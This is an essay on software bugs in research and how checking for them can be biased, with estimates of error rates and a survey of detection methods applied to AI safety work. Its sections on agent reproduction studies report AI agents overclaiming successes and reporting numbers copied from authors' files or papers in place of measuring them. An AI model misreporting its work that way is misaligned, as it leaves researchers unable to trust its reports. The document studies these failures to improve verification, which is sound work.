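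However, their pre-analysis plan named the first question as the primary outcome, and the answers to it provide almost no evidence of an effect. The combined result depends on the second question, which the researchers decided to use after running the experiment. On that question, about 2% of applicants caught the error for the first time when the result was surprising, compared with 0.5% when it was expected. This comparison also assumes that two contradictory results prompt people to recheck equally often, whichever result comes first.

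The effect was 1.7 points in 2024 (p = 0.03) and 0.9 points in 2025 (p = 0.47). In an earlier pilot with 247 candidates, it was 6.7 points (p = 0.11). Only the 2024 result was statistically significant, but all the estimates are positive, so the experiment is modest evidence that surprise helps people find bugs. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the combined estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of almost 3 points.

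Skill did not seem to remove the bias. Among all applicants, those with above-median scores on the earlier questions caught the error more often, but whether the result was surprising mattered at least as much for them as for the others. The experiment did not test whether people also check less when they want a result to be true. Ferman and Finamor think this is likely, and researchers usually have more at stake in a result than these applicants did.

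Research on professional programmers is consistent with this. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, a 2017 review, reports that testers tend to run more tests that confirm a program works than tests that could reveal a failure.

### How selective checking biases a literature

Suppose 200 studies measure a treatment that has no effect, and each has a bug that shifts the result by 10 points, up in half the studies and down in the other half. The researchers expect a positive effect, so they check negative results more carefully. When they find a bug, they fix it and get the correct answer, zero.

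| Bugs caught in positive results | Bugs caught in negative results | Bugs left | Average result of the 200 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 200 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 120 | 0 |
| 20% | 60% | 120 | +2.0 |
| 7.8% | 9.2% | 183 | +0.07 |

The second and third rows have the same number of bugs left, but only the selective checking in the third row creates a false average effect. There, 80 studies are 10 points too high and 40 are 10 points too low. Combining more studies would not remove this bias, because the errors no longer cancel out.

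The last row uses the detection rates from the World Bank experiment. The bias almost disappears because people miss nearly all the bugs in both directions. Selective checking does the most damage when people are good at finding bugs but look only when a result surprises them.

Checking mainly the results that look surprising can also hide a real discovery. *Error detection bias in research*, a blog post by neq1, describes a researcher who expects a treatment to multiply a risk by 1.5 and would not be surprised by anything from 0.9 to 2. If the true figure is 0.6 but a bug changes it to 1.4, the researcher has little reason to look for the bug, whereas 0.6 would have been surprising enough to prompt a careful check.

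### Results that safety researchers expect

AI companies often expect reassuring results. If the previous model scored low on a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer will probably expect a slightly better model to score low too. Finding no signs of deception also looks normal. Ferman and Finamor raise a similar concern about placebo tests, in which researchers check for an effect where there should be none. They expect and hope to find nothing, so a bug that hides an effect can easily go unnoticed.

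Other researchers expect alarming results. Someone studying deception in AI models may design a test because they think the model will deceive. If a bug deletes the instruction that forbids an action, the model may take that action and appear disobedient. The researcher would have little reason to suspect the prompt. An alarming result may also attract more attention than a dull one.

Critics can correct some of this because they have different expectations. Herndon, who thinks austerity is counterproductive, doubted the debt paper's findings from the start. Similarly, a developer has good reason to check outsiders' alarming claims about its model, as outsiders do to check its reassuring ones. But outsiders can seldom rerun a company's internal tests, whereas the developer can usually rerun a published one, so a false reassurance from inside a company is more likely to survive than a false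 alarm from outside it. Redwood, for example, had to rely on OpenAI's data when it reviewed the exposed reasoning.

Researchers also expect new models to do better than old ones. People examined the tests when a strong model scored low on CORE-Bench and when scores on SWE-bench Verified stalled. But METR's unwanted penalty made the strongest models look better than they were. This fitted a rising trend, so researchers had no obvious reason to check for an error.

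In interpretability, few people would know what value to expect for a feature inside a language model, so even a badly wrong number might not surprise them. Baggerly and Coombes describe a similar problem with medical tests, where a doctor may know that a high value of a single marker is a bad sign but has to take a 50-gene signature on trust.

Bugs can also make a good method look weak. A language-processing researcher who commented on neq1's post described an idea that should bring a large improvement but, because of a bug, brings only a small one. The researcher would have searched hard for a mistake if performance had got worse, but a small improvement just makes the idea look mediocre. Safety researchers could abandon a useful monitoring method for this reason, and if they never published the disappointing result, outsiders would have nothing to check.

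## How common such errors are

The best direct count of coding errors in published research comes from economics and political science, where people who examined the code found errors in about a quarter of the papers. There seems to be no comparable count for interpretability or AI evaluations. Surveys in other fields give rates from 15% to 75%, but they measure very different things, and any figure for safety research is partly a guess.

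### Economics and political science

Brodeur et al. recruited teams to reproduce 110 articles (79 in economics and 31 in political science) that 12 leading journals published in 2022 and 2023. Each team ran the original code on the original data, looked for mistakes in the code and tried other reasonable analyses. Teams averaged 13 working days per article, though this varied widely. They usually chose an article from a short list, and only 3.6% said they chose it because they doubted its main results.

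Most of the published numbers came out again. When counting coding errors, the teams ignored trivial faults such as missing packages and broken file paths. An earlier version of the work, by Brodeur, Mikola and Cook (2024), in *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, gives the exact count of studies with errors as 26 of 110, or 24%, and sorts the errors by the part of the analysis they affected:

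| Where the error was | Articles |
|---|---|
| Control variables (other factors the analysis adjusts for) | 10 |
| Sample or observations | 8 |
| Main independent variable (the supposed cause) | 5 |
| Dependent variable (the outcome) | 4 |
| Estimation method | 2 |
| Statistical inference, such as standard errors | 2 |
| Other | 5 |

The numbers add up to more than 26 because some articles had several errors. Three-quarters of the entries concern how the code built its variables or selected its observations, and few concern the statistical model. The errors in the divorce study and the debt spreadsheet also occurred at this stage. One of the most serious errors gave many or all of the observations the wrong label for whether they had received the treatment under study.

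Neither version reports how often an error changed a conclusion, only that some errors did not and that several were major. The closest figure to a rate comes from 23 cases in which a team rewrote the analysis, usually in different statistical software. Ten of these gave slightly different numbers, and three gave major differences, which Brodeur and colleagues define as those that matter for at least one of the paper's claims. Three out of 23 is 13%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 34%. In another case, a team ran the original code in a newer version of the statistics program R, which generates random numbers differently by default, and about half the main claims no longer held.

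The 24% is probably too low even for these journals. The teams may have missed errors, and only about 30% of the articles came with both the raw data and the code that cleaned it, so most teams could not check the cleaning stage. If the teams caught errors in 60% of the articles that had them, the true share would be 39%. The journals were also unusually open. All require authors to share data and code, and most have a data editor who runs the code before publication.

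The rate was higher in economics (26%) than in political science (16%). Brodeur and colleagues suggest that economists' programs are longer and so have more room for mistakes. That is plausible, but with only 31 political science articles, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Gene names and retractions

Some human genes used to have names such as *SEPT1* and *MARCH1*. Microsoft Excel turns these names into dates without warning when a researcher opens a list of genes. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, a 2016 survey of 18 journals, found altered names in 704 (19.6%) of the 3,597 papers that had gene lists in Excel files.

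In *Gene name errors* (2021), Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues repeated the survey on a wider range of journals for 2014 to 2020. They opened each file their program flagged to confirm the error, and found altered names in 3,436 of 11,117 papers, or 30.9%. Part of the increase came from better detection, because the new program also recognised the five-digit numbers Excel uses to store dates. The yearly rate stayed between 28% and 33%, so the publicity after 2016 had no visible effect. In a small check of files published in June 2022, *Gene Updater* found date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene names, or 35%. By then the committee that names human genes had begun renaming the most vulnerable ones.

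These percentages cover only papers with gene lists in Excel. The 2021 survey started from 166,139 genomics papers, and the affected ones are 2% of that total. The surveys did not measure whether the altered names changed any conclusions. Some researchers have argued that these errors rarely matter, while Abeysooriya and colleagues see them as a symptom of relying on spreadsheets, where errors are hard to see among thousands of rows. The rate was higher in prestigious journals, at 44% in Nature, perhaps because their papers include more and longer lists. If so, the rate partly reflects how much material each paper contains.

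Retractions are a much poorer guide to how common errors are. In *The Epidemiology of Errors in Data Capture, Management, and Analysis*, Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues read 884 retraction notices for medical papers published from 2011 to early 2020, after excluding gross misconduct. Of these notices, 42% described problems in producing or collecting the data and 28% in preparing or analysing it. The second group includes clear slips, such as switching the experimental and control groups, but also poor choices of statistical method.

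The 28% is a share of retracted papers, not of all papers. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI systems in science, journals retracted about 20 of every 10,000 papers in 2022. If 28% of those had faults in preparing or analysing data, they made up fewer than 6 in every 10,000 papers. The economics teams found coding errors at a rate of about 2,400 in 10,000. The fields differ, but a gap that large suggests most papers with bugs are never retracted.

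The retraction notices support the suspicion that authors catch their own mistakes more often than the famous cases suggest. Authors had started the retraction in 59% of the notices that identified who did.

### Machine learning papers

Readers can look for errors without the code by checking whether a paper's numbers agree with one another. For instance, if a model found 30 of 40 faulty programs, its detection rate must be 75%. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) applied such checks to 49 papers that compared machine-learning methods. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) reports that 22 of the 49 (45%) had demonstrable errors. Typing mistakes can cause these inconsistencies as easily as bugs can, and the checks would miss a bug that produces wrong but consistent numbers.

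Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and the average rose over time. Most were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might affect how a reader interprets the results. People checked 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 83% of them. GPT-5 found only 60% of the mistakes that the researchers planted in their own papers. Correcting for both figures gives about 6.5 real mistakes per paper.

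More than half of these mistakes were in formulas and proofs, and none were in code, because the system read only the papers. The study shows that reviewers at the main AI venues miss many errors, but it gives little evidence of how many bugs are in the code that produced the results.

A few studies have looked at the code itself. In *scicode-lint*, an AI model confirmed at least one fault in the code of 24 of 32 scientific papers that used machine learning (75%), and in 12 of 17 papers in a second set (71%). Many of the faults were minor, such as a slow loop or a setting that makes exact reruns impossible. Only five of the 85 confirmed faults in the first set belonged to the most serious group, which includes data leakage, so at most five of the 32 papers had a serious fault that the tool caught.

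*ReproRepo* (2026) collected 7,553 user complaints about reproducibility from the public code pages of papers at NeurIPS and ICLR. The complaints concerned 1,149 of the 12,686 papers in the set, or 9%. Not every complaint is about a bug, and code that nobody has tried will have no complaints, however bad it is.

A paper can also contradict its own code. *ReproBridge* (2026) had AI agents compare the two and recorded 238 contradictions, such as a learning rate (the size of each training step) that was ten times larger in the code than in the paper. It warns that these are not human-validated error rates. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an AI agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 computational physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them, though these concerns are not yet confirmed errors. In a separate comparison on 340 statistical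 claims, an agent and a human audit agreed on 86%, and a third check found mistakes in both.

### Analyses written by AI

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, November 2026) gives an unusually detailed count of errors in code written by AI. Gao and Xiao had AI agents re-estimate the main claim of each of 324 papers, typically in 192 reasonable ways. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote the program that made the estimates. Another, running on Claude Opus 5.5, checked the program and recalculated three randomly chosen estimates.

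In the first round, the checking agent found that the programs for 49 of the 324 papers (15%) had errors that made the estimates unreliable. It found less severe errors, which it rated serious, in the programs for 186 papers (57%). These errors were in new code that the agents wrote, not in the published papers.

Agents then fixed the programs and checked them again, for up to four rounds. This left no known critical errors, but 69 papers still had a total of 108 serious findings, partly because from the second round on, the system sent a serious finding back for repair only if the same check had also found a critical one. Most of the remaining findings concerned documentation, diagnostics or statistical inference, and 14 of them, in 13 papers, could change an estimate.

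Comparing the 15% for the AI agents' first drafts with the 24% for published economics papers would be unfair to the agents, because a human economist's first draft presumably has more bugs than the published version. However, the checker was an AI model from the same developer as the writer, and Gao and Xiao did not measure how many errors it missed. They acknowledge that mistakes may have survived both the checks and the audits.

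### What each rate counts

| Material | What counts as an error | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| 110 economics and political science articles | A non-trivial coding error that a team found | 24% of articles |
| 11,117 papers with gene lists in Excel | At least one altered gene name | 31% of papers |
| 49 machine-learning papers | Demonstrable errors, from consistency checks | 45% of papers |
| 2,500 AI papers | A potentially substantive mistake in the paper itself | 24 to 36% of papers |
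| Code from 32 scientific papers using machine learning | Any fault that an AI model confirmed | 75% of papers |
| 111 computational physics papers | A substantive concern raised by an AI agent | About 40% of papers |
| AI-written programs for 324 finance papers | An error that made the estimates unreliable, before repair | 15% of programs |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless. The first and last rows are the most useful for safety research because both come from checking analysis code directly for errors that could matter, but neither gives the share of published conclusions that are wrong.

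### Soergel's calculation

In *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results*, the software engineer and biologist David Soergel (2015) calculated how many bugs to expect by multiplying five quantities: the number of lines of code, the share of them that run, the errors per line, the chance that an error meaningfully changes the result, and the chance that the changed result still looks plausible.

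Soergel assumed that a typical medium-sized bioinformatics analysis has 100,000 lines of code, of which 20% run, with 10 errors per 1,000 lines. That makes 200 errors in the code that runs. He then assumed that 10% of errors change the result and that 10% of the changed results look plausible, which leaves two errors that produce wrong but plausible results. He called the probability of a wrong output "effectively 100%", which is somewhat overstated, because an average of two errors gives an 86% chance of at least one if errors occur independently.

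For a small, carefully tested program, he assumed 1,000 lines that all run, one error per 1,000 lines, a 10% chance that an error changes the result, and a 50% chance that the changed result looks plausible. These assumptions give a 5% probability of a wrong but plausible output.

The estimates of 5% and 86% differ only because of their inputs, which Soergel described as "rank speculation". Cutting the error rate in his first example from 10 per 1,000 lines to one lowers the answer from 86% to 18%. He had some basis for the error rate, since commercial software is estimated to have 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines and even the most careful companies rarely get below one. He had no data on how many errors change a result or escape notice.

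### An estimate for interpretability and evaluation code

A shorter version of Soergel's formula gives the chance that a project has at least one coding error that alters a reported number:

probability = 1 − exp(−L × d × s)

The expected number of defects that alter a reported number without anyone noticing is L × d × s, where L is the number of lines of code written for the project that run, d is the number of defects per line, and s is the share of defects that have this effect. If these errors occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−L × d × s).

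Suppose a project has 3,000 lines, one defect per 1,000 lines, and a 10% chance that each defect alters a reported number. The expected number of defects that alter a reported number is 3,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the probability of at least one is 26%. With 10,000 lines, that probability is 63%.

All these inputs are assumptions. The line counts fit Soergel's figure of 1,000 to 10,000 lines for about a year of a bioinformatics graduate student's work, but an interpretability project could be shorter or longer. One defect per 1,000 lines is optimistic for researchers without training in software engineering, while a 10% share may be pessimistic, since Soergel's two examples imply 1% and 5%. These two guesses partly offset each other because the estimate depends only on the product of d and s. Ten defects per 1,000 lines with a 1% share would give the same answer.

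| Defects per 1,000 lines | Share that alter a reported number | 1,000 lines | 3,000 lines | 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 3 | 10% | 26% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 63% | 95% | Over 99% |

The finance study allows a partial test of the assumption that errors occur independently. Its first check found 67 critical errors in 324 programs, an average of 0.21 per program. If the errors had been distributed at random, about 19% of the programs would have had at least one, but only 15% did. For serious errors, the formula predicts 68%, but the actual figure was 57%. Errors cluster in some programs, so the formula somewhat overstates how many projects contain errors.

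An error can change a number without changing a conclusion. Of the 13 economics rewrites that gave different numbers, three gave major differences. If about a fifth of number-altering errors also change a main conclusion, the 26% for a 3,000-line project falls to 6%, and the 63% for a 10,000-line project falls to 18%. The one-fifth figure is a guess from very few cases, and some of those differences may have come from the software rather than from a bug.

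### What raises or lowers the rate in safety research

Fast publication probably makes software errors in research more common, because researchers have less time to notice a mistake before they share a blog post or informal update. These posts also have no data editor to run the code, though a rerun would repeat any error that doesn't make the code fail.

Using AI to write research code could raise or lower the error rate. An agent can produce thousands of lines in an afternoon, so projects may grow longer while people read a smaller part of each. The first drafts in the finance study show what can happen without a check. But agents also make it easy to audit code repeatedly. A group that uses AI to write its code will probably have more errors than before if it never audits the code, but could have fewer if it audits every program.

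Interpretability researchers seldom know what number to expect, so more of the defects give believable results and survive to publication, which raises s rather than d.

Shared libraries reduce the code that each project has to write, and a library with many users probably has fewer defects per line than a script with one user. But they also make errors in different projects less independent. Suppose 100 projects each write their own 1,000 lines of code to read a model's activations, and each project has a 10% chance of a harmful bug. About ten projects will have one. If all 100 use one library with the same 10% chance, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 90% chance that no projects are affected and a 10% chance that all are.

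Many people can also use code without reading it. Soergel gives the example of BLOSUM62, a standard table of scores for comparing protein sequences, which biologists used for 15 years before anyone noticed that its makers had miscalculated it. Open code helps only if someone runs it critically, and the complaints in *ReproRepo* show that some people do. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying machine-learning research, points out that released code can contain mistakes that invalidate an experiment but are invisible in the paper.

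Large benchmarks need a different calculation because each task may have its own tests. If each of 500 tasks has a 1% chance of a faulty grader, the chance that the benchmark has at least one is over 99%. But the expected number is five, which can change a score by only about one percentage point. It is therefore more useful to estimate how many tasks are faulty and whether the faults favour some models. Known fault rates are much higher than 1%, at least 16% for SWE-bench Verified and about 30% for SWE-Bench Pro, though many of those faults were poor choices of test rather than bugs.

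### A range, and how to narrow it

A reasonable estimate is that a typical interpretability paper, or an evaluation harness written for one study, has a 15 to 60% chance of containing at least one coding error that alters a reported number. This assumes 3,000 lines of code and between 0.5 and 3 such errors per 10,000 lines. The economics result of 24% falls within this range, and that count probably missed some errors. The chance of an error that changes a main conclusion is lower, perhaps 3 to 17%. Both ranges depend on judgements about the inputs, so they are not confidence intervals. The chances could be higher in a field that writes much longer programs.

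The number of lines is the easiest input to improve, because anyone could count them in public repositories. Measuring the number of harmful defects per line requires an audit. Researchers could pick 100 interpretability and evaluation papers at random, have people who did not write the code examine or rewrite each analysis, and record whether each error changed a number or a conclusion. If they found errors in 26 of the papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with errors would be about 18 to 35%, much narrower than the present range.

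They would also have to measure what the auditors miss. One method is to plant known bugs in some of the programs, as Bianchi and colleagues planted mistakes in papers. Another is to have two teams audit the same code separately. If each team finds 20 errors and only ten are the same, each has found half of the other's errors. This suggests that each team finds about half of all the errors, and that the total is around 40. That estimate would be too low if some bugs are hard for everyone to see.

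## Which checks catch which errors

Rerunning an analysis is the simplest check on research code, but it repeats most bugs. Other checks can find those bugs, though each can miss some. For example, a second programmer who rewrites the code from a paper's description may misread the same sentence the first programmer did, and a test with a known answer misses any bug that its input does not trigger.

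### Rerunning the code

The best evidence on reruns comes from the social sciences. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 600 papers published in 62 journals from 2009 to 2018. Authors had made their data available for only 146. The team tested claims from 145 papers, rebuilding the dataset from its original sources for some of them. They reproduced the published numbers exactly for 52.6% of the papers tested and at least approximately for 72.1%, meaning effects within 15% and p-values within 0.05 of the original.

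| What the team had | Exactly reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| The authors' data only | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Only the original sources of the data | 11.0% | 38.1% |

Journal policies seem to help. Exact reproduction succeeded for 40.3% of papers in journals with no relevant policy, 70.5% where the journal required authors to share data, and 71.9% where it required data and code. The rate was 65.0% in journals that also checked reproducibility themselves before publication, but only two of the 62 journals did so in 2018, and the figure rests on too few papers to show that these checks don't help. Miske and colleagues call the evidence on policies suggestive. Most of the journals with policies were in economics and political science, where researchers may have kept better records anyway.

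A rerun can reveal a missing file, a miscopied number, or a script other than the one the authors used. It would have exposed the Duke paper that printed a chart for the wrong drug. But a reproducible result can still be wrong, and Miske and colleagues list coding errors among the reasons.

Rerunning code is more useful when something about the setup changes. Chemists found the bug in the NMR script only when they ran it on different operating systems, and trying a second computer takes almost no effort.

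AI agents have made reruns much easier. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code behind 221 results from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1%. Almost all the results had been identical across three manual runs, so these rates measure the agents' performance rather than the quality of the papers.

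Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code and Codex both identified all ten as impossible when they had only the authors' files. When they also had the published paper, accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90.0% for Codex, because the agents tended to report the number printed in the paper. Anyone who uses an agent to rerun an analysis should therefore hide the published results from it.

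### Reading the code

Someone who reads a program can notice a mistake that every rerun repeats. A reader who knew no economics could have seen that the debt spreadsheet's formula stopped short of the end of its table. Most bugs are less visible, and a reader has to know what the code should do to find them. Reading the code does not reveal errors in the data it loads, such as the figures that falsely showed Uzbekistan's economy collapsing.

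The software researcher Les Hatton, in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, cites evidence from software engineering that inspections are effective at finding defects. A survey of 868 scientists who program, cited in *scicode-lint*, found that scientists make limited use of them. Careful reading is also slow. The teams that checked economics and political science papers averaged 13 working days per paper, though they did not spend all of that time reading code.

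Journals' in-house checks usually test only whether the code produces the published numbers. By mid-2025, 19.4% of the 62 journals in the social science study ran such checks. These checks were common at the economics and political science journals where about a quarter of papers still had coding errors.

The ERROR project at the University of Bern pays people to find mistakes in published papers, much as software companies pay "bug bounties" to people who report faults. According to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, the reviewers check the code, statistics and citations of highly cited papers, mostly in psychology. Science Surf's *A bug bounty program in science* reports a budget of 250,000 Swiss francs over four years and a fee of up to 1,000 francs per paper, plus a bonus that increases with the seriousness of the errors. At the full fee, the budget would pay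 for 250 checks, or fewer with bonuses.

A paid outsider has less reason than the authors to trust a result that looks right. But bonuses for finding serious errors give the checker a reason to exaggerate, so someone else needs to judge how much each error matters. *ERЯOR*, a University of Zurich project, aims to estimate the benefits of paid checking relative to its costs, which would help show whether the idea is worth copying.

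Automatic analysers can detect misuse of the programming language, such as a calculation that uses a variable before it has a value. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) used them to examine more than five million lines of scientific and engineering code in regular use, and found about 12 serious faults per 1,000 executable lines of Fortran, a language common in science. These tools are quick, but they cannot detect that a scientist has subtracted a correction that should have been added, because the subtraction is valid Fortran.

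### Writing the analysis twice

Independent reimplementation can catch that kind of mistake. Its most thorough test in science comes from the oil and gas industry, which sends sound into the ground and uses software to turn the echoes into a picture of the rock. Because the companies were rivals, each had written its own programs for the same published algorithms. Hatton and Andy Roberts tested nine of these packages on the same data, using a 46-page document that fixed the order of the steps and every setting. They compared the results after each of 14 main steps.

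The packages' results agreed to six significant figures at the start and only one at the end. Geologists needed two or three to decide where to drill, and Hatton warned that differences this large could put a $20 million well in the wrong place. Results from a single package run on different computers agreed to four figures, so hardware could not explain the disagreement. Nor could a fault in any single package, because different packages were furthest from the rest at different steps.

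Several times, Hatton and Roberts reported a discrepancy to the developers of a package. Each time, the developers found a fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. The faults had been there for some time, even though every company had a quality system and a written testing policy. Some outputs had shifted by one or two positions, much like the gene list at Duke.

Comparing the intermediate results made the faults easier to trace, since a disagreement that first appears at step six probably comes from that step. On other steps, which the companies' own methods defined less exactly, the packages disagreed two to seven times as much. Two people who rewrite an analysis from a vague methods section may therefore disagree without either having made a coding error.

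### When two programs share a mistake

Programmers working separately can also make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported an experiment with 27 students at two universities. Each student worked alone from the same specification to write a program that decided whether radar echoes justified launching an interceptor missile. The researchers then ran every program on the same million inputs.

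The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs. Four students had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults affected two or more programs, including programs from different universities.

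A later experiment, reported in *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, was more encouraging. Its 20 separately written programs contained 61 distinct faults, only seven of which were similar across programs. Five of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. Ambiguities in the specification caused the other two.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI agents from several developers. The agents wrote 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed the entry test. Over a million inputs, two or more of the 48 failed on the same input 429 times, against 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and they occurred across different agents and languages.

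The extra versions still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131. About 68% of the possible groups never failed, although some of these must have contained two flawless programs that outvoted a faulty third.

Comparing two analyses is easier than controlling a missile system, because the researcher doesn't need a vote to settle a disagreement and can investigate it instead. Two programs can fail on the same input but give different answers, so the joint failures in these experiments overstate how many errors a comparison would miss. A comparison misses only the errors that give both programs the same wrong number, and these are most likely where the description is unclear or the problem is hard.

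A second version takes roughly as much work as the first, as Hatton pointed out, which is why few research groups write one. They can save most of the effort by rewriting only the steps between the raw data and the main result. For example, the sociologists who exposed the divorce error recalculated only one number.

### Inputs with a known answer

Some tests need no second program because the right answer is known in advance. The first step in the seismic comparison only converted numbers from one computer format to another, so every package should have given the same values to within about 0.001%. Two did not, and their developers confirmed that both contained subtle errors. The resting brains, the table of zeros in the tumour-microbe data and the motionless robot were also tests with known answers.

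For an AI evaluation, the easiest version of this check to run is an agent that does nothing. If a task requires work, this agent should fail it, so a pass points to a fault in the grader or the task. An agent that answers at random is also useful. On 400 questions with four options each, it should score between about 21% and 29%, and a score well outside that range suggests that the harness is parsing answers incorrectly or that the answer key is wrong. On BBQ, the do-nothing agent would get a perfect score, which would show the team that they need to report how many questions the model answered.

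These agents cannot reveal a grader that rejects correct work, so the team also needs to test the grader on correct solutions. The official solution is a poor choice because developers have usually checked their tests against it. A correct solution that someone else wrote differently works better, and would have exposed the pylint problem in SWE-bench Verified.

Interpretability researchers rarely know the right answer for a large model, but they can test their analysis tools on a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that they built themselves. They set its weights by hand, or write a short program and convert it into weights. For example, the first layer might record which word came before each word, and the second might use those records to continue a repeated phrase. If a tool places the recording step in the second layer, its layer numbers are probably off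 by one.

A hand-built network is much tidier than a trained one, so a method that works on it may still fail on a real model. The test also runs different loading code, so it would not have caught a mistake that affected only Llama 3.1. Researchers can check for some of these problems in the large model itself by adding a strong, recognisable pattern to the activations at one layer and one word, then confirming that their script finds it there and nowhere earlier. The code that adds the pattern should not share its indexing with the code that reads it, or the same mistake could affect both and go unnoticed.

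Another control is an untrained network, which has the same structure as the real model but random weights. A classifier meant to detect what a model has learned about truth or deception should do much worse on it. If the scores are similar, the classifier may be using leaked labels or simple cues in the text. The untrained network's score will not always be at chance, because the words still pass through it, so researchers should look at the difference between the two scores. If they also shuffle the labels as a control, they should do so before any other processing, because the tumour-microbe team shuffled them too late to reveal a leak.

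All of these tests can catch a bug only if the input triggers it. Every program in the student experiment had passed 200 random tests with known answers before the main trial. One of them used *y[i]* where it needed *y[j]*, and failed on only 1,297 of the million inputs. A fault that rare would escape 200 random tests 77% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would require about 2,300 tests. Some faults are rarer still. Hatton cites a study of IBM products in which about a third of the faults took more than 5,000 years of running time to cause a first failure.

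Deliberately awkward test cases are therefore more useful than extra random ones. For an evaluation, these might include an empty answer, an answer in an unusual format, a run that reaches the time limit and a tool that returns an error.

### Reading transcripts

A transcript is the record of what an AI system wrote and did during a run. Reading transcripts can show whether a failure came from the model or from the setup around it, which a pass rate cannot show.

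In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. They then had another model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, read each run's transcript, logs and saved files, with instructions to treat the agent's final report as unverified and trace every number to the calculation that produced it.

The agents claimed 128 successes, but the auditing model counted only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the auditor confirmed 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed too few, reporting 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. In nine runs, the main fault was that the agent reported a number from the authors' files instead of measuring it.

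The transcripts also showed a weakness in the test setup. On papers whose authors had released everything necessary, MiniMax-M2.7 failed eight times because it could not install or build the software. Five of these failures involved packages with no ready-made version for the processors in the researchers' cluster, so the agent might have scored higher on an ordinary computer. But the machine was not the only cause, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also encountered missing versions and in one case built the package from source.

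The auditing model can make mistakes too. Three people split up all 396 runs that had started and graded them without seeing the model's scores. The model's judgments of which runs had succeeded agreed with theirs at an F1 score of 0.82 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines false alarms and misses.

A team that reads transcripts itself should choose them at random and include successful runs, because reading only failures cannot reveal undeserved passes. If a fault affects 5% of runs, sixty random transcripts have a 95% chance of including at least one example. The reader still has to recognise the fault. A bug in code that runs after the transcript ends, such as code that calculates an average, will not appear in any transcript.

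### Audits by AI agents

Agents can also look for bugs in published code. *ReproRepo* tested this with user complaints it had collected about machine-learning papers. Each agent received a paper and its code but not the complaints. The agent could not run the code or use the internet, and had to list the problems a user would most likely encounter. A language model then compared the agent's first ten findings with the real complaints.

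The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, found exactly the same problem for 25.4% of the complaints about papers from the 2026 ICLR conference, and the same problem or a related one for 58.1%. For 89.7% of the papers, it found something related to at least one complaint. An audit cost $1.26 on average.

To measure false alarms, the researchers gave the agents code in which the authors had already fixed a problem. The agents still reported that problem in at most 3.5% of cases. This test covers only one kind of false alarm. The researchers also examined 89 cases in which the agent's top finding did not match the only recorded complaint, and all 89 findings had concrete evidence. Most concerned missing files, software requirements or instructions, and only three were contradictions between the paper's procedure and the code.

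The agents were best at finding wrong or incomplete setups. They had more trouble with crashes late in a run and with code that finishes but gives the wrong number, because these problems often don't show until someone runs the code. Users complain only about problems they notice, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent can find silent errors. Letting the agent run the code should help, since MechEvalAgent's judgements of interpretability projects became much less reliable when it could only read the code.

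The published paper helps in this kind of audit because an agent looking for contradictions needs to know what the authors say they did. Codex found an exact match to at least one complaint for 59.7% of papers when it had the published paper and for 50.7% when it did not. However, the paper misled the agents that reran social science code.

*scicode-lint* takes a narrower approach. A large AI model writes 66 questions about known mistakes, such as whether a program uses test data to scale its training data. A small model that runs on a single graphics card then asks all 66 about each file, which takes one to two and a half minutes. It answered 97.7% correctly on short examples made for the purpose, but did worse on more realistic code:

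| Material | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written files with 148 planted bugs | 58% | 85% |
| Data-science notebooks, for leakage through preprocessing | 65% | 100% |
| Code from 38 papers, used to improve the questions | 62% | Unknown |
| Code from other papers, held back until the end | 54% | Unknown |

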